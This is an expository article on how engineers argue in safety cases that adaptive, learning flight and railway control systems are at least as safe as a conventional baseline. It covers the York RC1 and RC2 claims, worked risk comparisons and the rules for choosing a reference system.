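# Safety cases for adaptive and learning-enabled systems: arguing that adaptation is no less safe than a conventional baseline

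## Safety cases and systems that change while they run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies write safety cases for aircraft systems, railways, cars and medical devices, and in some of these industries a regulator must accept the case before the system enters service. Engineers developed the methods for writing them for machines whose behaviour is settled before delivery. But some control systems change their own behaviour while they run. For example, a flight controller might relearn how to fly an aircraft after wing damage, and its designers cannot fully describe beforehand what it will do. One way to justify such a system is to argue that adaptation makes it no less safe than a conventional system that does not adapt.

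### The parts of a safety case

In a safety case, claims state what is supposed to be true of the system, evidence includes test results, analyses and inspection records, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claims. Rushby, in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, contrasts safety cases with certification by standard, where the standard specifies only the evidence that a developer must produce. The reasoning that connects that evidence to safety stays in the minds of the people involved. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe this reasoning as an implicit safety case.

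Every case also has a context, which fixes the system, the environment and the meaning of words such as "acceptable", and it has assumptions, which the argument needs but does not itself establish. Rushby writes the logical core of a safety argument as

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

which reads: under the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the system or design S satisfies the claim C. Where engineers can put part of a case into this form, a theorem prover will refuse to complete the proof until the statement includes every assumption it needs. The engineers can then ask of each assumption what supports it, what circumstances would make it false, and what would follow if it were. Whether the assumptions are plausible remains a matter for human judgement.

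The claims in a safety case are mostly about hazards. Diemert and Weber take their definitions from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. An accident is an unplanned event that causes a loss, such as an injury or damage to property. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident under the worst conditions in its environment. A delivery robot that has strayed off the pavement is in a hazardous state even if no car is coming. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A function is safety-critical if performing it incorrectly, at the wrong time or unintentionally could contribute to a hazard or an accident, or could fail to limit the effects of one. Because accidents always involve the environment, engineers must assess the safety of the whole system in its environment, rather than of a component alone.

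Researchers at the University of York developed goal structuring notation (GSN), which sets out a safety case as a tree. Claims appear as goals, the steps that break a goal into smaller ones as strategies, and items of evidence as solutions at the bottom. Contexts, assumptions and justifications sit at the side. In *Safety Case Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid give a deliberately simplified example in which two goals support the top goal, that a control system is safe.

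One of the two main goals is that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard. Its context is a list of hazards from an earlier analysis and a set of tolerability targets. Three smaller goals support it: the first hazard can no longer occur, the second has a probability below one in a million per year, and the third below one in a thousand per year. The justification for the second figure is that one in a million is the limit for catastrophic hazards. The evidence is formal verification, which is mathematical proof about the design, and fault tree analysis, which traces a hazard back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The other main goal is that the developers wrote the software with a rigour appropriate to the hazards. Its evidence is records of the development process, with a stricter level for the primary protection system than for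 the secondary one.

Safety engineers call the hazard branch a product argument, because it covers what the system does, and the development branch a process argument, because it covers how people built it. If the original analysis missed a hazard, the control system can be dangerous even when every claim in the tree is true. Rushby accepts the general objection that a large safety argument may look plausible and still contain flaws.

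### What makes a system adaptive

*Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007), a University of York report on adaptive flight control, defines a system as adaptive if nobody can predict its behaviour from the initial software design, the current and recent inputs, and the state of the hardware, including any failures. A neural network that learned in flight to compensate for wing damage would meet this definition. Responding to changing conditions is not enough, because all controllers do that. The report gives the example of a controller that measures air pressure and alters its commands accordingly, which is not adaptive because engineers can say before the flight what it will do at any given pressure.

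Recent inputs alone are not enough to predict a learning controller's next command, because they leave out what the controller learned earlier. If the controller contains no randomness, someone with its complete history of inputs could in principle work out the command. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), likewise observe that predicting an adaptive system's performance requires knowing its learning history. They drop the terms "deterministic" and "nondeterministic" partly because a system of either sort may adapt.

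Their own definition is based on the mechanism. A control loop collects data, analyses them, decides and acts. In a non-adaptive system, the decision step picks a response that engineers worked out in advance, for example by looking up settings in a table by airspeed and temperature. Aircraft have long used this approach, which is called gain scheduling. An adaptive system refines its own settings, observes the effect on performance, and refines them again. Jacklin (2008) reported in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that controllers with learning algorithms had not been deployed commercially, and blamed the certification process.

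Research on self-adaptive software defines adaptation more broadly than the FAA study does. Diemert and Weber imagine a parcel robot that finds the edge of the pavement by switching between stored profiles as it travels, each suited to a type of pavement or weather. They count this as adaptation, although the FAA study's definition excludes choosing from a fixed set. In this broader sense, runtime adaptation includes both changing configuration and learning, though learning is much harder to assure.

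Their account also divides a self-adaptive system in two. The managed system does the work, which for the robot is navigating and making deliveries. The managing system monitors the managed system and its surroundings, and changes the managed system's configuration to meet a goal, such as two deliveries an hour. It commonly uses a loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution around a shared store of knowledge. The split helps with safety analysis because only the managed system acts on the world. The managing system can contribute to a hazard by selecting a bad configuration, but the hazard arises when the robot drives into the road. Engineers can therefore look for hazards where the managed system meets its environment.

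Engineers must still examine each kind of change the managing system can make. Adjusting a robot's voice control to a local accent is unlikely to endanger anybody, but altering its steering for wet weather might. Diemert and Weber count an adaptation as safe only if no configuration it can produce, and no step on the way to one, leads to a hazardous state. Engineers could check this case by case for a robot with four stored profiles, but a system that learns may have a practically unlimited number of possible configurations.

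### Learning before and during operation

The safety case depends largely on when the system adapts. Offline adaptation happens entirely during development. For instance, engineers train a neural network and then freeze it, so that its learned parameters stay the same in service. In online adaptation, the system keeps changing while it operates. Wilkinson and colleagues call such a system fully adaptive if it changes continuously and partially adaptive if it changes only occasionally.

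Offline adaptation allows engineers to collect evidence before anyone depends on the result. One of the York researchers had seen a proposal for an aircraft fuel gauge that used neural networks. The developers planned to train the networks on known fuel quantities, measure the error, and control the learning statistically to put an upper bound on it. However, offline adaptation prepares a system only for situations its designers imagined. A frozen network will interpolate between its training examples, but its usefulness after an accident depends on how well those examples represent the actual damage. Online adaptation can respond to the damage itself, so Alexander and colleagues hypothesised that it would be more useful, but they did not test this. They also judged online adaptation harder to assure, because the controller's behaviour is not fully known before operation.

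A frozen network is hard to classify. It is hardly adaptive by the York test, because the learned numbers are part of the design at delivery and anybody can run the network on a given input to see its output. But Alexander and colleagues offer a second definition, which they call non-obvious, that adaptive systems are those for which conventional safety arguments could be misleading. A frozen network can easily meet this definition because of how aviation has certified software.

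### The trouble with certifying against a specification

In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) noted that civil aviation certification rests on developers completely specifying and verifying a system's correct behaviour before it operates. DO-178B, a 1992 guidance document, was the main route to approval for airborne software for about two decades. Rushby explains that, under DO-178B, safety analysis works down from the aircraft through its subsystems to the software requirements, and the developer then shows that the code matches those requirements exactly. This works as long as the requirements are complete and right, because code that meets them will then also be safe.

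The requirements for a fully adaptive system are incomplete on purpose, because the system will learn some of its behaviour in flight. Rushby concludes that such a system has no clear way to comply with DO-178B.

Alexander and colleagues show what goes wrong if a developer tries anyway. A neural network has an execution engine, a fixed program that applies the rules the network has learned. The engine is ordinary deterministic software, so a careful team could develop it to level A, the strictest in DO-178B, and present a sound case that it meets its requirements. The case would establish very little about safety, because the aircraft's behaviour depends on the learned rules, which the case does not cover. The team would have verified the implementation without validating the behaviour. This is true whether the network is frozen or keeps learning, although the team can at least go on to study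 a frozen network's rules.

Wilkinson and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that developers could extend the verification to the learned values themselves. The learned parameters are generally real numbers, so even within a narrow range they can take infinitely many values, and no review, test or conventional analysis can show that the system meets its requirements at all of them. Testers also need to know the correct output in advance, which is hard to determine for a system that reached its present state through unobserved learning. The first reason is perhaps weaker than it looks, because sensor readings are real numbers too, and testers of ordinary software handle them by sorting inputs into classes that the program should treat alike. Wilkinson and colleagues would like to do the same for learned states, but they reported in 2016 that nobody yet knew how to define the classes or measure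 how much of the learned space a set of tests had covered.

The York researchers concluded that safety arguments for adaptive systems must rest mainly on the product, with process arguments in support. A safety argument therefore needs evidence about how the system behaves, however good the development records are.

### What has changed since DO-178B

A new edition, DO-178C, appeared in December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. Holloway (2015) writes in *Explicate '78*, a study that sought to uncover the assurance case implicit in the document, that DO-178C has the same purpose as its predecessor. The more useful change for adaptive systems is the accompanying supplements, including one on formal methods and one on model-based development. Wilkinson and colleagues considered DO-178B inadequate on its own and thought DO-178C and its supplements promising because they rely less on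 testing and more on mathematical analysis. But they cautioned that somebody must first do the substantial system-level work of producing verifiable requirements, and they recommended starting with a structured safety case.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has since said much the same about machine learning in general. In a 2024 concept paper, it stated that existing development assurance methods do not suit learning processes and proposed extending them with "learning assurance". This is planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the trained component meets its requirements and works on data it was not trained on. This shifts much of the scrutiny from code to training data. EASA also said it would at first accept no supervised-learning component (one that learns from labelled examples)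 at the two highest levels of criticality, A and B. Alexander and colleagues had presumed level A for flight control software, so the York report's central example would fall outside this limit.

The difficulty remained in 2026, when EASA told a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization that the usual flow-down of requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour. WG-114, EUROCAE's working group on artificial intelligence in aviation, lists its machine-learning standard, ED-324, as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. A companion study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, has a target of June 2027. The first edition of ED-324 concentrates on offline supervised learning, and a 2024 NASA report on evidence for learned components in aircraft similarly focuses on static networks. Standards work has thus begun with the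 networks that most resemble conventional software, rather than with controllers that keep learning in flight.

### An absolute or a comparative claim

A developer who cannot specify everything a system will do may still be able to argue that it is safe enough, and can frame the claim in two ways. An absolute claim is that the system meets a fixed safety target, such as the limit of one in a million per year in the GSN example, regardless of how safe other systems are.

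The York report's nearest equivalent uses the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The developer must show that the risk is tolerable and that reducing it further would cost more than it gained. Alexander and colleagues also require that the adaptive system behave safely in conditions where a conventional one would not, and that only adaptive techniques could provide this benefit.

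A comparative claim is that the adaptive system is at least as safe as a baseline, the conventional, non-adaptive system the developer compares it with. The York researchers assume that conventional control could behave safely in normal conditions. If so, the baseline can replace part of the missing specification, because a tester who does not know what a learning controller should do can check what the conventional controller would have done. The baseline is no longer a useful reference in conditions that are unsafe for it, such as after severe wing damage, and Alexander and colleagues expect adaptation to be most valuable in those conditions.

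## The claim that the adaptive system is at least as safe, and its parts

The comparative argument in the York report starts from a diagram that sorts an aircraft's behaviour into three regions. A drone cruising in light wind is behaving normally. If a sensor fails and the drone keeps flying but handles less well, its behaviour is abnormal but safe. If it loses part of a wing and its controller cannot keep it steady, its behaviour is unsafe. Alexander and colleagues assume that adaptation is valuable mainly because it enlarges the abnormal but safe region and shrinks the unsafe one. They note that it might also improve control or manoeuvrability, but their argument does not rely on either.

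The boundaries between the regions depend on the controller. The same wing damage might lead to unsafe behaviour under a conventional controller and safe behaviour under an adaptive one. Engineers need fixed boundaries to compare the two, so Alexander and colleagues use those of the conventional system. They then ask how the adaptive system behaves in conditions that the conventional one handles normally, handles abnormally but safely, or cannot handle safely.

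Their core principle is that adaptation should bring a benefit without increasing risk. They offer two main ways to turn this into a safety claim. RC1 is the comparative claim, and RC2 is the claim that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

### What the adaptive system has to match

Alexander and colleagues divide RC1 into three subgoals. In the normal region, the adaptive system must behave the same as the conventional system. It must also behave the same in the conventional system's abnormal but safe region, for example after a sensor failure that the conventional system can cope with. Finally, it must behave safely in some of the conditions that are unsafe for the conventional system. The authors accept that no control system can contain the most severe damage, so this subgoal covers only part of the unsafe region.

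"The same" here means close enough that any difference has no significant effect on how well the aircraft flies. Two controllers could move the rudder by slightly different amounts in a gust and still count as the same. The comparison is harder if the baseline is an aircraft with a pilot, because some manoeuvres may be acceptable only when nobody is on board, and it is hard to describe what a human pilot would have done.

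Requiring an adaptive controller to behave the same as the conventional one is in one way stricter than requiring it to be at least as safe. An adaptive controller that coped with gusts much better would fail the first requirement, even though it might be safer. However, testers can check for the same behavior directly by comparing the two controllers.

In another way, requiring the same flying qualities is too weak a test of safety. Flying qualities describe how an aircraft handles from moment to moment, and two controllers may handle alike for years before a rare combination of inputs makes one of them fail. If the conventional controller loses one aircraft in a hundred million normal flights, one that loses ten in as many flights might feel no different to fly.

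### Emergency features in ordinary flight

RC1 also rests on the assumption, which Alexander and colleagues label RC1A1, that behaviour meant for emergencies cannot increase the risk in the normal region or in the conventional system's abnormal but safe region. Suppose a drone can relearn how to fly after wing damage. If a faulty sensor makes a healthy wing look damaged, the controller may start correcting for damage that does not exist. It could then lose an aircraft that the conventional controller would have landed.

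RC1A1 covers the conditions that engineers did not test. It would follow from the first two subgoals if the adaptive system behaved the same as the conventional one in every condition within these two regions. But engineers can test only a sample of conditions, and an emergency feature may stay inactive throughout the tests.

Alexander and colleagues thought that RC1A1 should perhaps become a goal, which the developer would have to support with evidence. They described it as essentially a validation issue, meaning that engineers would have to check it on the actual system. This seems right, because the design determines whether an emergency feature can activate on a healthy aircraft, whereas many assumptions in safety cases concern matters outside the developer's control, such as the weather. To support RC1A1, they suggested showing either that the damage-tolerance features do no harm in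 the two regions even when active, or that the features cannot activate there.

Elsewhere, the York report does set much the same condition as a goal: adaptive behaviour must not compromise safety in the normal and abnormal but safe regions. It also sets a goal for systems that detect when the aircraft has crossed from one region into another. They must detect this accurately enough to prevent false activation of emergency modes, or at least to make it acceptably unlikely. This second goal is weaker than RC1A1, which allows no increase in risk.

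In *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, Rushby (2008) similarly requires any onboard system that deals with rare emergencies to work when needed and not to introduce new malfunctions. Protective features have put flights at risk before. Rushby gives the example of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose pilots were trying to recover from a major upset on 12 May 1997. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. Its fault-detection mechanisms treated this reading as implausible and reset the flight displays, so the pilots lost their instruments in the middle of the recovery. The feature was not an adaptive controller, and the aircraft was already far from normal flight, but the incident clearly shows a protective mechanism acting in a situation that its designers had not anticipated.

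The problem is different if the adaptive controller flies the aircraft all the time, because there is no emergency mode to trigger. For this case, Rushby suggests proving that the controller works for any values it might learn. Learning would then affect its performance but not its safety.

### Adding up the risk

RC1 compares the two systems region by region. A developer could instead compare their total risk per flight. To do so, sort flights by the worst conditions that each one meets. Let e be the exposure, which is the share of flights that fall in a region, and let p be the probability of losing the aircraft on such a flight. The total risk is then

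R = eₙpₙ + eₐpₐ + eᵤpᵤ

where n stands for the normal region, a for the abnormal but safe region and u for the unsafe region, all as the conventional system defines them. "Conditions" here means what happens to the aircraft, such as weather, failures and damage. If an adaptive controller crashes a healthy aircraft on a calm day, the loss counts towards pₙ.

The following figures are purely illustrative.

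| Region | Share of flights | Probability of loss, conventional | Probability of loss, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.99 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Abnormal but safe | 0.009999 | pₐ | pₐ |
| Unsafe | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the unsafe region, the conventional system contributes 0.000001 × 0.9 = 9 × 10⁻⁷ to the total, and the adaptive system contributes 0.000001 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷. Adaptation therefore reduces the risk by 4 × 10⁻⁷ per flight, or one aircraft saved in every 2.5 million flights. The other two regions contribute the same to both totals, so they do not affect the comparison.

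Suppose that the adaptive system is more dangerous than the conventional one in normal flight. To cancel the gain, pₙ would have to rise by 4 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.99, or about 4.04 × 10⁻⁷. That would be roughly a fortyfold increase, from 10⁻⁸ to about 4.1 × 10⁻⁷.

The fortyfold margin amounts to only one extra loss in about 2.5 million normal flights. Engineers could see the improvement from 0.9 to 0.5 in a few dozen simulated emergencies, but they would need millions of normal flights to observe the extra losses that cancel it.

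### Who bears the risk

With a smaller increase, the two ways of comparing can give different results. Suppose the adaptive system makes normal flight ten times as dangerous, raising pₙ to 10⁻⁷. In ten million flights there will be about ten emergencies of the kind that the conventional system handles unsafely. The conventional system loses nine of these aircraft and the adaptive system loses five. In normal flight, the conventional system loses about 0.1 aircraft on average and the adaptive system about one. Total losses outside the middle region therefore fall from about 9.1 with the conventional system to about 6 with the adaptive one.

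The adaptive system is therefore no worse in total, but it is worse in the normal region. The conventional controller would almost certainly have landed the extra aircraft that the adaptive one lost there. A claim of "no worse in total" allows added risk to people on ordinary flights so that more people survive emergencies, but a claim of "no worse in every region" does not.

One defence of the trade is that nobody knows when boarding whether the flight will have an emergency. In the example, each passenger's overall risk falls by about a third, provided that passengers are similarly exposed to emergencies. If an airline's aircraft suffered severe damage on fewer than about one flight in 4.5 million, its passengers would be worse off with the adaptive system, even though passengers as a whole would be safer.

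The trade is harder to defend for the unmanned aircraft the York researchers had in mind. With nobody on board, the main danger is to people on the ground. The operator gains from each damaged drone that returns, while people who live under its usual routes bear most of any added risk in normal flight.

If both systems have the same exposures, a system that is no worse in every region is also no worse in total, because no term in its sum is larger. But adaptation might change the exposures, because an operator who trusts a drone to survive damage may send it where damage is more likely. Suppose this doubles the share of flights in the unsafe region to 0.000002. That region then contributes 10⁻⁶ to the adaptive system's total, compared with 9 × 10⁻⁷ for the conventional system in its original use. The operator therefore loses more aircraft than before, even though the adaptive system is at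 least as safe in every region.

RC1 as written also has a gap, because its third subgoal covers only part of the unsafe region and RC1A1 covers none of it. In the example, the conventional system still saves one aircraft in ten in that region. An adaptive system that saved every aircraft in 5% of these emergencies and lost every aircraft in the rest could satisfy all three subgoals and RC1A1. Its probability of loss in the unsafe region would nevertheless be 0.95, higher than the conventional system's 0.9. A further subgoal could close the gap by requiring the adaptive system to be no more likely than the conventional one to lose the aircraft in the part of the unsafe region that the third subgoal does not cover.

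Despite these problems, comparing region by region has a practical advantage, because engineers can compare how two controllers behave in normal flight without knowing how often aircraft operate in each region. To calculate total risk, by contrast, a developer needs to know how often aircraft suffer severe damage and how often each system would then fail, and these estimates may be very poor. Alexander and colleagues assume that classical safety analysis, including probabilistic methods, will not apply to every part of an adaptive system's operating envelope.

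### Emergency modes that switch on by mistake

Some adaptive systems would take over only when the aircraft is otherwise likely to crash. Rushby thinks that a certification authority might then relax its concerns about the adaptive controller itself, but would have "extreme concern" about the mechanism that activates it. In his 2009 slides, Rushby gives an upper bound on the risk of such a system. With his terms for a missed switch combined into a single probability m, it is

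risk ≤ f × c₁ × m + (1 − f) × c₂ × w

Here f is the proportion of flights that need the adaptive mode, c₁ is the harm from failing to adapt on one of those flights, and c₂ is the harm from adapting on a flight that does not need it. The term w is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could trigger the mode wrongly. Very few flights need the adaptive mode, so 1 − f is close to one, and w must be very small if c₂ is large.

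In the worked example, adaptation saves 0.4 aircraft for each genuine emergency. If every mistaken switch destroyed the aircraft, two mistakes for every five emergencies would cancel that benefit. If only one mistaken switch in a hundred did so, it would take forty mistakes per emergency to cancel it. The developer can reduce the risk either by making mistaken switches rarer or by ensuring the adaptive mode can also fly a healthy aircraft.

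A similar trade-off exists in nuclear reactor shutdown systems. Littlewood and Rushby's *Reliability of Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is “Possibly Perfect”* analyses a design in which either of two channels can order a shutdown. The second channel makes it less likely that the system misses a needed shutdown, but it can also shut the reactor down unnecessarily. The risk from missed shutdowns is small partly because dangerous situations are rare. Their rarity does not limit the risk from unnecessary shutdowns, because the channel can order one at any time. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that this added risk must be acceptable in return for the reduction in missed shutdowns. Their reasoning concerns total risk, whereas RC1A1 would not allow any added risk in the regions that the baseline already handles safely.

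### The alternative claim about reasonably practicable risk

RC2's four subgoals concern whether there is a safety benefit where the conventional system is unsafe, whether adaptation is needed to provide it, what it would cost to reduce the risk further, and whether the remaining risk is tolerable. None requires the adaptive system to be as safe as the conventional one in normal flight. Read literally, RC2 would allow the tenfold increase in normal-region risk, as long as the risk was tolerable and the developer could not reduce it at reasonable cost. Alexander and colleagues may not have intended this, since they say that RC1A1 also implicitly underpins the subgoal about cost.

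In other respects, RC2 is more demanding than RC1. If a second conventional controller, with fixed settings for a damaged wing, could provide the same benefit, the adaptive system might still satisfy RC1 but would fail RC2 because adaptation would be unnecessary. It would also fail RC2 if a cheap extra sensor could reduce the probability of loss in an emergency from 0.5 to 0.4, even though 0.5 is better than the baseline.

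RC1 and RC2 also need different evidence. For RC1, engineers mostly need to compare how the two systems behave. For RC2, they must also examine alternative designs and estimate the cost of improving the current one, which depends on how they develop the software and train any neural networks. Under ALARP, developers sometimes have to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Alexander and colleagues set this stricter test aside because, they argue, it would change the required ratio of cost to benefit but not the structure of the argument.

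RC1 has no subgoal about tolerable risk. An adaptive system could be at least as safe as a dangerous baseline and still be too dangerous to use, so RC1 can justify a system only if the baseline is acceptable. European railway rules similarly presume that the current railway is safe. Van Veen (2017) explains in *Is it safe enough* that people who change part of the railway can justify the risk by comparison with similar systems, by following codes of practice or by estimating the risk explicitly.

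### Patterns without precedents

Safety engineers usually develop a reusable argument, or pattern, from arguments that others have already used. Kelly and McDermid had observed the same approaches recurring across safety cases, especially within a single industry. In 2007 no safety cases for adaptive flight control existed, so Alexander and colleagues derived RC1 and RC2 from first principles. They called their patterns tentative and thought it "highly improbable" that all of them would last.

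In 2008, Alexander, Kelly and McDermid followed this work with a York report on safety case patterns for advanced control software. York researchers had more to build on for software in general. Hawkins and Kelly's *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* drew on earlier work and current good practice, including existing standards.

Adaptive systems still offered few examples to learn from. Wilkinson and colleagues reported in a 2016 study for the FAA that aviation had so far made only limited use of adaptive software. Calinescu, Gerasimou, Kelly and colleagues (2017) found that research on assuring self-adaptive software was also limited. Much of it provided evidence about a single aspect, such as the controller's functions or its decisions to adapt, and such evidence is only one component of a full assurance case.

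A Norwegian project drew on the 2008 York report to develop a pattern language, a set of patterns with rules for combining them. Hauge and Stølen proposed it in 2011 in *Towards Patterns for Handling Safety Critical Adaptive Control Software* and called it SACS (Safe Adaptive Control Software). It combines patterns for requirements, designs and safety cases, so an engineer who chooses a design can also find a suitable way to argue that it is safe.

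One format for a safety case pattern requires the developer to document five things about adaptation. For a controller that recalibrates its own settings, the objective is the purpose of the recalibration. The precondition is what must be true before it begins, for instance that the current settings lie within a range that engineers have shown to be safe. The postcondition is what will be true afterwards, for instance that the new settings also lie within that range, and the developer must explain why this guarantees safety. Under transition, the developer explains why a system that meets the precondition will always meet the postcondition after it adapts. Under variability, the developer describes how much the system and its service may change, and why this will not harm safety.

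This reasoning resembles mathematical induction. If the system starts in a safe state, and each adaptation leaves it safe and ready for the next one, it will remain safe however many times it adapts. RC1 includes no such argument. A controller that matches the baseline during testing may no longer match it after another month of learning, so the developer needs some reason to believe the subgoals will still hold.

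Hauge and Stølen illustrate their approach with a design pattern called Trusted Backup. An adaptive controller and a conventional controller run in parallel, while a monitor checks the adaptive one for anomalies. A switch gives control to the adaptive controller only if the monitor detects no anomaly and the system is in a state where the adaptive controller can do no harm. Otherwise, the conventional controller takes over.

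This design fits the first two subgoals of RC1 well, because the conventional controller is available throughout the regions that it handles safely. It may do little for the third, because the conventional controller cannot fly the aircraft safely if it regains control after severe wing damage. The switch would need to leave the adaptive controller in charge in those conditions to provide the benefit that the York researchers wanted.

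Hauge and Stølen also point out that developers cannot argue for improved safety if they introduced adaptation only to improve performance. For example, a controller that learns to save fuel would not support the third subgoal of RC1. Its developer could still try to show that it was no less safe than the baseline, but that claim would be narrower than RC1. RC2 would not fit either, because its first two subgoals concern a safety benefit that only adaptation can provide.

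The project had broadened by 2014, when Hauge's doctoral thesis, *SaCS* (2014), presented the language under the name Safe Control Systems, with a library of 26 basic patterns. Hauge and Stølen tried the method on a nuclear power plant control system and on a railway interlocking system, which prevents conflicting train movements.

The nuclear study concerns a reactor that varies its output to follow electricity demand. The controller that moves the control rods recalibrates itself as the fuel burns up. Hauge and Stølen produced requirements, a design that used patterns such as Trusted Backup, and an outline of a safety case, but they did not build the system or submit the case to a regulator. The study is therefore evidence that the method's own developers could use it to plan an adaptive system, but not that the resulting argument would persuade an assessor.

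The patterns in the nuclear study include Code of Practice, Cross Reference and Explicit Risk Evaluation. These names closely match the three routes that van Veen describes for European railways, and Cross Reference appears to correspond to comparison with a similar system. If so, comparison with a baseline is one option among several in the pattern language, much as Alexander and colleagues offered RC1 and RC2 as alternatives.

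## Choosing and defining the baseline system

RC1, the York claim that an adaptive system is at least as safe as a conventional one, does not specify which conventional system. For a survey drone with an adaptive flight controller, the baseline could be the same drone with adaptation switched off, the older drone it replaces, a conventional controller that engineers could have designed for it, or a human pilot flying it remotely. The adaptive drone may be safer than some of these and more dangerous than others.

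### One controller, several baselines

Suppose the adaptive drone loses 10 aircraft in every million flights. The figures are invented.

| Baseline | Losses per million flights | Is the adaptive drone at least as safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Same drone, adaptation switched off | 20 | Yes |
| Older drone that it replaces | 30 | Yes |
| Best conventional controller for the new drone | 8 | No |
| All remote pilots | 12 | Yes |
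| Alert, well-trained remote pilots | 6 | No |

Switching adaptation off leaves the airframe, sensors and missions unchanged, so any difference in losses comes from the adaptation. But if the designers never tuned the controller to fly without learning, the switched-off version may be worse than any conventional controller a company would sell. The figure of 20 would then show how heavily the controller relies on learning, but very little about how a conventional controller would perform.

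An operator deciding whether to replace its fleet needs to compare the new drone with the older one. That comparison is a poor test of adaptation, because the new drone also has better motors and sensors. With a conventional controller, only 8 of the new drones would be lost per million flights. The new hardware therefore accounts for the whole improvement, and adaptation adds two losses per million flights.

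The conventional controller for the new drone may exist only as a design. A standard control model is enough for the behaviour checks that Alexander and colleagues propose, but a claim about accident rates needs more. Nobody has flown this baseline, so its accident rate of 8 is an estimate, and a developer who makes that estimate has an interest in making it high.

For RC1, the best conventional controller for the same aircraft is still the most relevant baseline, because the claim is about how adaptation affects safety. A developer who reports only that the new drone beats the old one has not shown that effect.

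### What the definition must fix

The baseline needs a precise definition, because two people can mean different things by "the old drone". The definition should state the drone's configuration, including its software version, sensors and control settings, and its state of maintenance. Maintenance matters because a factory-fresh adaptive drone will compare well with a ten-year-old conventional one that has worn actuators.

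If a person operates the baseline system, that person's work is part of its configuration. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that engineers often rely on a human operator to keep a machine within the conditions it can handle, as when a pilot declines to fly into extreme weather. An autonomous system must do this itself, so a comparison that covers only steering and braking would miss the difference.

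The definition must also specify the operating conditions. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examines two sets of rules for automated vehicles, UN Regulation 157 and the EU's regulation 2022/1426, which both take human driving as the baseline. Only the EU regulation ties the criterion to the system's operational design domain, the specific conditions it is designed for. Without that link, a developer could compare a vehicle that drives only on motorways with people driving on every kind of road.

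Even when two systems operate in the same conditions, a difference in how often each meets them can reverse the comparison. Suppose a conventional drone crashes 2 times per million flights in calm weather and 20 times in storms, while an adaptive drone crashes 3 and 25 times, so it is worse in both. If the conventional drone makes half its flights in storms and the adaptive one only a tenth, their overall rates are 11 and 5.2 crashes per million flights, and the adaptive drone looks twice as safe. With the conventional drone's mix of weather, the adaptive drone's rate would be 14. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how data from vehicles on the road can show how often they meet each condition. Engineers can then add up the risk across scenarios, weighting each crash by its severity.

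Severity depends on what counts as harm. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, counts only harm to people, whereas UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, also includes damage to property and the environment. Some losses do not fit easily into either definition. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that obstructed emergency services in San Francisco. The fire department counted 74 such incidents. Nobody definitively showed that any of them injured a person, so a comparison of injuries would leave them out, even though delaying a fire engine puts people at risk.

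Finally, the definition should state how uncertain the baseline's risk is. If the conventional drone has lost three aircraft in a million flights, the 95% confidence interval for its true loss rate is about 0.6 to 8.8 per million flights. An adaptive drone with a true rate of 5 per million flights could therefore be safer than the baseline or about eight times as dangerous.

### How railways choose a reference

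Railway engineers have long used comparison to justify new systems. The GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it as one of several ways to judge whether a risk is acceptable. According to iTeh Standards' *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017), the standard's second part defines neither safety targets for particular railways nor an approval process, so it leaves that judgement to others.

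French law has a nearly identical principle called GAME, for "globally at least equivalent". A decree of May 2003 imposed it on urban guided transport, such as metros, according to STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport. The principle now also applies to automated road vehicles that carry people or goods on set routes or in set zones. STRMTG's *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) explains how to show compliance.

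Because the requirement applies "globally", a weakness in one part of the system may be acceptable if the developer can justify it by a gain elsewhere, or by an operating measure such as stricter maintenance. This is closer to comparing total risk than to RC1, which compares region by region. But the French guide does not let a developer take credit for passengers who switch from ordinary road transport to the new system, however many accidents that might prevent.

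Koopman and Widen are concerned about the opposite effect. Mass transit is far safer than human driving, so robotaxis that were as safe as human drivers could still increase deaths by drawing passengers off buses and trains. The French rule limits the comparison to the system itself, which a developer can control and an assessor can check. But it would not count these additional deaths, so a government that cares about total deaths would have to consider them separately.

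The guide requires a reference system to have run for at least two years with a good record, to perform comparable functions and to work in comparable conditions. The developer must list every difference between the two systems, including differences in use and maintenance, and show that none of them lowers safety. An independent body evaluates the choice of reference system. Where regulations or recognised technical standards apply, the developer must follow those before turning to comparison.

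French law normally requires an automated road system to use another automated road system as its reference. The developer of a driverless shuttle therefore cannot simply compare it with a bus that has a driver. If the shuttle is the first of its kind, it has no reference, and the law allows a separate safety study instead.

EU Regulation 402/2013 sets similar conditions for changes to railways. A reference system must:

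- have proved in use that its safety is acceptable, and still qualify for approval in the country that will introduce the change;
- have similar functions and interfaces to the new system;
- operate under similar operational conditions;
- operate under similar environmental conditions.

If a reference meets these conditions, the regulation treats the risks from the hazards it covers as acceptable for the new system too. The developer can derive safety requirements from the reference's safety analyses or its accident record. Where the new system differs, the developer must show that it is at least as safe, or add safety measures to address the differences.

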